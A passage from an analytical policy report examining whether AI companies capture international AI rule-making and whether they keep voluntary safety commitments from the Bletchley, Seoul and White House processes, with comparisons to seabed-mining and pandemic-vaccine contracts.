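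Admiration for executives or the hope of a job can also change officials' outlook. One interviewee thought politicians adopted executives' opinions because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Others mentioned the "revolving door" between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. An aide to the Democratic leader in the US Senate became a policy executive at Microsoft. The interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, and several expected it to get worse once there were rules for former officials to interpret.

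A summit gives executives more of this kind of access and puts them beside heads of government as apparent equals. That very likely has some effect, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the companies' wealth and fame, which they would have anyway.

### Access to the drafting of the EU code

The most detailed evidence for the charge that companies write their own terms concerns the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Drafting began in September 2024 in four working groups with expert chairs, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. In April 2025 two campaign groups that investigate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an account of the process based on insider interviews and confidential lobby papers.

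According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said they never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible.

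Google, however, complained to the European Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers in the same process. They did heavily outnumber developers, but a company in a small meeting with the chair can have more influence than a hundred organisations muted on a video call.

The Commission had also hired three outside organisations to help with the drafting, and all of them had commercial ties to developers. The lead consultancy, Wavestone, had recently won a Microsoft partner award. The think tank CEPS counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. The contractors seem to have spent most of their time organising meetings and collecting or summarising comments.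 Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The lobby papers are better evidence of capture than the seating arrangements. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones, and the third draft made that change. A duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

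This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than anything known about the summits. The code can be measured against a statute, the AI Act, and one of the Act's stated purposes is a high level of protection for fundamental rights. The code's text was also changed in a way the companies had requested in writing. But their stated objection was that the draft went beyond the Act. If they were right, the amendment brought the code closer to the statute and was not capture by Carpenter's measure. That depends on what the Act requires on discrimination, a legal question that cannot be settled from the lobby papers.

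Pressure also came from the American government, whose mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped to write the AI Act feared dilution by both company lobbying and the Trump administration. The campaigners' report also came out before the final code, so it cannot show how the process ended. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) still accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

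The drafting gave companies a form of power that they lack when they lobby over a statute. A voluntary code needs their signatures, so they could threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would stay out unless the draft changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that officials therefore wanted to give them enough to get them to sign.

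Companies kept a formal role after the code was finished, through a taskforce of signatories that supports its implementation and first met on 30 January (WKO, *AIG Newsletter 16 February 2026*, 2026). Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that the EU's system has gone beyond consultation. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, they believe large companies have become "co-stewards" of AI governance because they supply the infrastructure and help define how risk assessment works in practice. CircleID adds that the Commission's AI Office chairs the taskforce and still assesses compliance and enforces the Act, and that a company can comply without signing the code.

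### Lobbying without a seat

Companies excluded from international arrangements would still lobby the governments that took part. They lobbied hard over the AI Act, a statute that no company signed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) accused senior European policymakers of giving technology giants disproportionate access late in the negotiations, when companies were trying to limit the rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other applications run. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* later compared the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a set of proposals to amend EU digital laws, with companies' lobbying positions.

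American companies have behaved in much the same way. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that developers made testing agreements with the American safety institute in August 2024, but large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review from the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Wei and colleagues similarly report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

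Treaties are also vulnerable to regulatory capture, as the dispute over verifying the Biological Weapons Convention showed. An opinion article in PoliticsHome accused Britain and the United States of trying to exempt the private sector from the Council of Europe's AI convention, though it does not show that companies asked for this.

Ball adds that other groups besides AI companies would try to influence a regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may see AI as a threat to their income and could press for rules that protect their position. Excluding developers from a negotiation would not remove the influence of these groups.

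Companies' ability to lobby from outside does not justify giving them more influence inside. As the EU code illustrates, a party whose signature officials need can bargain in ways that a lobbyist cannot. It seems that including companies adds this bargaining power to the influence they already have, and that excluding them would remove only that power.

### The complaint about open-source rivals

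Other critics think that large AI companies want too much regulation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. The same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Ng and LeCun feared that companies would get strict rules, whereas the unions wanted stronger rules and thought companies would prevent them. Evidence that Google and Microsoft weakened the EU code supports the unions' charge and, if anything, counts against Ng's.

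Ng's complaint is the closer of the two to Stigler's original theory. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. To use invented figures, a testing regime that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that even useful safety rules can put smaller firms at a disadvantage. American drug approval is easier for large, established firms to afford than for small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

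Some duties may also be impossible for open-weight developers to meet, however much they spend. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or switch it off. A rule that required either would in effect ban the release of weights.

Rules can avoid much of this by applying only to the most capable models. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency would have exempted companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold from licences and audits. The American testing framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Ball also notes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

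Wei's interviewees gave the incumbency argument little support. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of these doubted that developers were seeking such an advantage, because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered next to the cost of "billion-dollar training runs". Both reasons have weakened since early 2024, as the leading developers now have large revenues to protect and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

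Some of the accusers also have interests at stake. Meta was releasing open-weight models when LeCun made his accusation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate figures whose warnings about capture suit their own businesses, and cite LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. The LessWrong essay *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title as a name for this tactic, in which an industry warns of capture to escape regulation. These accusers can still be right, but their accusations need other evidence.

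Both sides tend to overlook Stigler's finding that small firms often did better under regulation than their size would suggest, because they had political weight. When the American government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. For this to happen, small firms need to be present or at least represented. Axios reported that only the companies with the largest models were invited to Bletchley Park, and that executives of medium-sized technology companies were frustrated at having no way to take part. Inviting only frontier companies may be sensible for a discussion of frontier risks, but it excludes the one group of companies with a strong reason to object to needless costs.

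### Evidence that would show capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of influence and searched for them in 100 news articles. Reuters had published 75 of the articles around the British, Korean and French summits and the final AI Act negotiations, and the other 25 came from a collection compiled by researchers. The team recorded 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and the breaking or stretching of existing laws. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles.

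The total is weak evidence of how much regulation companies have captured, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure this. The choice of articles had a large effect, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed the differences until they agreed. Several of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, could also occur without changing any rules. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for.

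To test the charge further, a researcher would need to choose a standard before looking at the result. For the EU code, the standard would be the AI Act. For a summit, it could be the host government's negotiating aims, if officials had written them down before the companies arrived. The researcher would also need a full set of drafts and a record of who asked for each change. The case for capture would be much stronger if early drafts of the Seoul commitments lacked qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "if at all" and the companies' comments asked for them. It would be weaker if government lawyers added the qualifications or they were there from the start.

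A comparison would help to show whether companies influenced the changes to a code or the changes merely coincided with their objections. Suppose the drafters weakened 30 of the 40 provisions that companies opposed, and 10 of the 40 that companies did not oppose. The difference between 75 and 25 per cent would suggest that company objections mattered. It would not show that the objections did harm, since companies might have objected to badly written provisions. A researcher would also have to ask how often the drafters accepted objections from unions and rights groups, and whether the official reasons for each change could be supported without information that only the companies had.

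Intent is harder to establish, and doing so usually depends on documents that companies do not publish. The Google and Microsoft papers became public only because someone passed them to campaigners. If a company praised a commitment in public while privately asking officials to remove its substance, that would be good evidence of intent. Accepting an expensive duty after arguing against it would be evidence that officials had kept their independence.

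Supporters of Ng's version of the charge would instead have to show that established developers sought a rule whose costs they could bear more easily than their rivals could, that the rule applied to smaller or open-weight developers without a matching gain in safety, and that fewer of these developers entered the market or released models as a result. The antitrust exemption would be a good place to look, because leading developers requested it themselves and it directly concerns competition.

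## Do companies keep what they sign?

Some of what companies did after the Bletchley and Seoul texts is on the public record. Most of the large developers published the safety frameworks they had promised, but many of those documents commit them to little. Access for British government testers was poor at first and later improved, but the American government reportedly interrupted it for a few weeks in 2026. It therefore makes sense to judge compliance with each promise separately.

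### Access for the British institute

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most leading developers were not letting the British institute test their models before release. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, London-based Google DeepMind had shared models before deployment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model, without giving the institute any time to examine it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

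The AI Security Institute itself was more positive but reported a similar number. In an update on tests it ran that April, it wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models, in breach of what had been agreed at the Bletchley summit. The charge is fair if companies made the promise that ministers described to Parliament, but it is much harder to sustain under the published Bletchley statement, in which no company agreed to hand over a model.

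Access improved in the second half of 2024, and testing before release, which Clark had thought so difficult, later became fairly normal. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their memoranda with the American institute in August, and the British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By November the British institute had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). That total probably includes models that were already public, since the April exercise used publicly available ones. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before deployment.

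The UK AI Security Institute's testing arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic remained voluntary, and in September 2026 it broke down. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic was declining for the second time in a month. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted an American review first "because they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work.

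A company's refusal at its home government's request is good evidence that its promises to foreign governments hold only as far as its own government allows, but poor evidence that the company breaks its word. A more carefully worded pledge to Britain from OpenAI or Anthropic could not have prevented the interruption, but an agreement between Britain and the United States might have. On this point, the record supports having states make the agreements.

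The institute is in an awkward position as a result. In 2024 officials expected legislation to put it on a statutory footing, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it still has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. On 12 October, a day after the Telegraph's report, the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. Because the institute depends on companies for access, it has an obvious reason to be tactful with them, though it may simply think that technical standards are its proper job.

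### Who published a safety framework

Several organisations have checked which companies kept the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. They reached different totals because they counted different things.

In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a policy for assessing and managing severe risks, according to that year's first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an evaluation organisation. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR counted xAI although its document was still a draft.

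The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025, asking whether each of the original sixteen signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. It concluded that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague even at companies that did comparatively well.

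METR counted again in December 2025 and found the same twelve companies as nine months earlier. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

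The most recent check, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven of the nine companies the index assessed had signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still did not.

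| Who counted | Evidence up to | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Publicly fulfilled every component of the promise | 10 of the original 16 fell short |
| METR | March 2025 | Published a policy on severe risks | 12 of 20 had done so |
| METR | December 2025 | The same | 12 of 20, with no new names |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Published a safety framework | 5 of the 7 signatories it assessed |

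Sixteen months after the deadline, at least two signatories were still plainly in breach, and neither seems to have faced any formal consequence. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have a document that regulators can read but the public cannot. That would serve some of the purpose of the Seoul promise but would not fulfil it, because the companies promised to publish their frameworks.

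### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out the hardest part of the commitment, the promise to stop. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and Nvidia covered only development, and Cohere covered neither.

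Six of twenty is much less impressive than twelve of twenty, and it still shows only whether a condition exists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the twelve documents promised. They turned established practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process.

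The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which is a long-established practice.

The results on risk thresholds bear most directly on the Seoul text, which called for thresholds that someone could assess. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to helping outsiders hold them to account.

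Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, and the Seoul signatories never promised to meet it. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored commitments on paper, which may not match what a company does. A company could therefore be more or less careful than its score suggests. The study is most useful as a measure of compliance with Seoul where its criteria match the Seoul wording, as they do on thresholds.

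### Late reports from Google and xAI

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published a short model card (a document describing a model and its tests) about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had said about which outsiders had tested the model, and they did not think that calling a publicly available model experimental excused the company.

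Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This answered only part of the complaint, because testing a model and reporting on it are separate duties.

The parliamentarians had a good case based on the purpose of the commitments, but a weaker one based on their wording. A safety report published a month after millions of people have started using a model is of little help to anyone deciding whether its release was safe. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so Google could publish late and still argue that it had published. The vague drafting let both sides quote the same document in their favor, and there was no one they could ask for a ruling.

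xAI's record is worse and easier to judge. The draft it issued for the February 2025 deadline applied to unspecified future models, and it said that it would revise the document within three months. It missed that date, released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, and published a finished framework on 20 August.

The finished version has a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute reports that under the framework, the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". But nothing in the Seoul promise lets a company exceed its threshold because the model is useful. The framework also does not identify who decides on deployment. One reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the institute's ranking.

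### Revisions to the promise to halt

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic has used this freedom most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, and five of the nine date from February 2026 or later.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, made the most important change. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause on its own if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that the new version replaced binding commitments of this kind with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It now promises to consider a pause, taking into account what its competitors are doing. Anthropic also added some safeguards. It publishes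 risk reports every three to six months and provides for outside reviews of them. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve.

The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause. Most of these revisions also strengthened other provisions.

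| Company | Revision | What became weaker | What became stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements in response to competitors | A separate report on whether safeguards work |
| Anthropic | February 2026 onwards | A promise to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing | Regular risk reports and outside review |
| Meta | April 2026 | An earlier promise to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce | Coverage of loss of control, and more detail on threats |
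| Google DeepMind | Versions up to April 2026 | Conditions for pausing in earlier versions | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use |

One reasonable argument for making a pause conditional is that a careful company that stops alone may lose influence to less careful ones without making anyone safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield modelled this problem in 2019. A conditional promise is easier to keep because it requires less of the company.

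But conditions of this kind can weaken one another. Suppose that three companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, which has a risk score of 1. The first company releases a model at 1.1, the second at 1.21 and the third at about 1.33, so the risk rises by a third without any company breaking its own rule. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because Anthropic had been the company others were compared with.

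It is harder to say whether these revisions broke the Seoul promise. The commitment not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold contains no exception for what competitors do, so a framework that makes stopping optional no longer seems to meet it. A company could answer that the text allowed its approach to evolve. That answer is much stronger if the company has explained its reasons, so an unexplained weakening is a clearer breach than an explained one. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat when companies kept no log of changes.

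Companies' actions in 2026 did not neatly match their written commitments. The Future of Life Institute points out that they retreated from their pledges while publicly calling for a pause. Yet OpenAI paused training that September, and Anthropic delayed its next model the same year. Anthropic had also held back Mythos from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. These were real restraints, and at least two came from companies whose written promises to stop had become weaker. They show that companies will sometimes stop work when they think it necessary, but a promise is meant to cover the occasions when they would rather not.

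### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades for AI companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

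Seven outside experts gave the grades, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each expert graded every area and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises, and the Seoul commitments are one of its 37 indicators. Companies also gain marks for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company could keep all its Seoul commitments and still lose marks on both. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long argued for aggressive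 action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they want. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised.

The evidence gathered for the index is more useful for judging compliance than the grades are, because a reader who distrusts the panel can still check that a framework exists or compare two versions of a clause.

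### The White House commitments of 2023

The most systematic study of compliance covers an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Because the companies made these commitments to the American government alone, the results are only indirect evidence about international arrangements, though many of the same companies later signed in Seoul.

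*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Each of the 16 companies got a point for an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The team settled the rest by discussion.

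The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged about 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, which they earned through their testing agreements with the American institute.

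These scores measure published evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. A company with excellent security but no public statements about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons not to tell potential attackers how their defences work. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security indicator had been met by at least one company through public statements, so the others could probably disclose more. Scores can also be too generous. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

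Vague wording caused much of the difficulty. Companies had committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, so the researchers had to decide what would count. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company, since a promise to protect model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models.

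### Whether signing made a difference

A company that does what it promised might have done it anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so signing there cannot have caused them to. By METR's March 2025 count, seven of the other 13 original signatories had published frameworks. Signing can therefore have prompted at most seven companies to publish their first framework.

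The deadline probably prompted several of those frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before it, and xAI issued its draft on the day the Paris summit began. Companies acting entirely for their own reasons would be unlikely to publish so close together. After the deadline, new frameworks stopped appearing. This suggests that a fixed date and a visible result can move companies that are willing but slow, while unwilling companies can ignore both.

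Comparing signatories with other companies is less informative. The seven Seoul signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index average about 1.4 out of 4.3, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign, average 0.7. But two companies are a very small comparison group, and both work under Chinese regulation. Alibaba Cloud also scored higher than two of the signatories, xAI and Mistral.

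Compliance rates are also hard to interpret because companies choose whether to sign. In the study of the White House commitments, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a high rate of compliance partly reflects which companies agreed to sign and who drafted the text.

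Later improvements are even harder to attribute to the commitments companies made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so a framework updated in 2026 may owe more to those deadlines than to the commitments.

Better evidence would require a record of what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part and what they changed as a result. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments included a request for such a report.

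### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the most important conduct takes place inside companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so the others may have done better or worse. Such disclosures tend to attract criticism that silence would avoid, which gives companies an incentive not to disclose.

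Promises to share information are just as difficult to verify. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had successfully shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved. There may be good security reasons for withholding those details, but the public has to rely on the Forum's own account.

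Independent testing would help, but outside testers are not fully independent. The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. Almost no company has an outside body review its safety evaluations. Government institutes are more independent because companies do not pay them, but they publish only some of their findings and need a company's consent to start testing.

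Companies could also have kept their commitments more often than the available evidence shows. A company that abandons a model it cannot make safe may have good commercial and security reasons not to disclose this. Researchers can count the models that companies released too early or documented too late, but not those that companies trained, tested and decided not to release.

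## Can a company's promise be made binding across borders?

A government can bind itself by making a public statement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had become legally bound when its president and ministers announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. International law has no such rule for companies, so a company that breaks a summit promise breaks no international obligation. To make the promise binding, someone has to attach it to something a court, arbitrator or regulator can already enforce, such as a contract, an association's rules or a statute. Other industries have done this across borders, usually by offering companies something they could not easily get elsewhere.

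### Deep-sea mining contracts

The deep seabed holds nodules rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state owns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area"), so no state can grant mining rights there. A company must get those rights from the International Seabed Authority, whose members are the states that have joined the Convention.

The company first finds a member state to sponsor it, normally its country of incorporation. It then submits a plan of work, which the Authority's technical experts review and its council of states approves, and signs a contract with the Authority. An exploration contract runs for 15 years and gives the company the exclusive right to explore a particular area, provided it accepts the Authority's rules and inspections. *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019)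 quotes the two articles of the Convention that divide the supervision. Article 153 gives the Authority the control it needs over activities in the Area, and Article 139 makes states responsible for ensuring that their companies follow the Convention's rules there.

If the company breaks the contract, the Authority can fine it. If serious, persistent and wilful violations continue despite warnings, the Authority can suspend or end the company's rights. The company can contest a penalty in its own name before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts. A mining company therefore has enforceable rights and duties under an international regime, although it cannot join the treaty.

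Nauru, a small Pacific state, had agreed to sponsor a company and worried that an accident could cost more than it could pay. The Authority asked the Chamber what a sponsoring state's obligations were, and the Chamber answered in February 2011, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber renders unanimous advisory opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011) holds that a sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, taking more care over riskier activities, but does not have to guarantee that it will. The sponsor is liable only if it neglects its own duties and that neglect leads to damage. If the sponsor has met its duties and the company cannot pay for the damage it causes, the victims may get nothing. The Chamber suggested that a trust fund could cover such cases.

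The Chamber also found that a sponsor needs laws, regulations and the means to enforce them to meet its duty, and that a contract with the company is not enough. Poor states owe the same care as rich ones, because companies might otherwise register in the states with the lightest rules, which the Chamber called sponsoring states "of convenience".

Even under this arrangement, a company can seek permission elsewhere. In April 2025 The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of Nauru's contractor, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the Convention and has its own seabed mining law. Many states objected. A contract with an international body strongly constrains a company only while that body controls access to what the company wants.

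### Supply contracts for pandemic vaccines

Influenza vaccine manufacturers need samples of new viruses, which national laboratories share through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu, objecting that companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's member states responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which companies give something in return for the material they receive.

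A manufacturer outside the network signs a contract called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2. The parties in the WHO model text are "WHO and Recipient". According to Wageningen University & Research, the manufacturer must also make an annual payment, which WHO uses to help countries with weaker laboratories and health services prepare.

The company chooses its obligations from a list. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* mentions donations of vaccine and diagnostic kits among the choices. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two options, including donating about 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine, reserving a similar share for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The exact percentage is negotiable.

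Timing matters as much as quantity. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, the contracts secure these products "in real time". If a factory made 40 million doses a month and had promised 10 per cent, WHO would get 4 million from each month's output. In the 2009 pandemic, poorer countries depended on donations that could come after paying customers had received their orders.

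Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration, and a manufacturer that abandoned its contract could lose access to material for its next vaccine. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes a review every four years, after which the parties renegotiate the contracts if necessary.

The supply obligations remain untested, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since the framework began. A manufacturer's home government could also block or delay deliveries, since a contract with WHO binds the company but not the government that controls its exports. In 2009 Australia had the vaccine maker CSL meet Australian needs before filling an American order. Britain's AI institute had a similar problem in 2026, when the White House wanted to review American models first.

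### A shared board for private security companies

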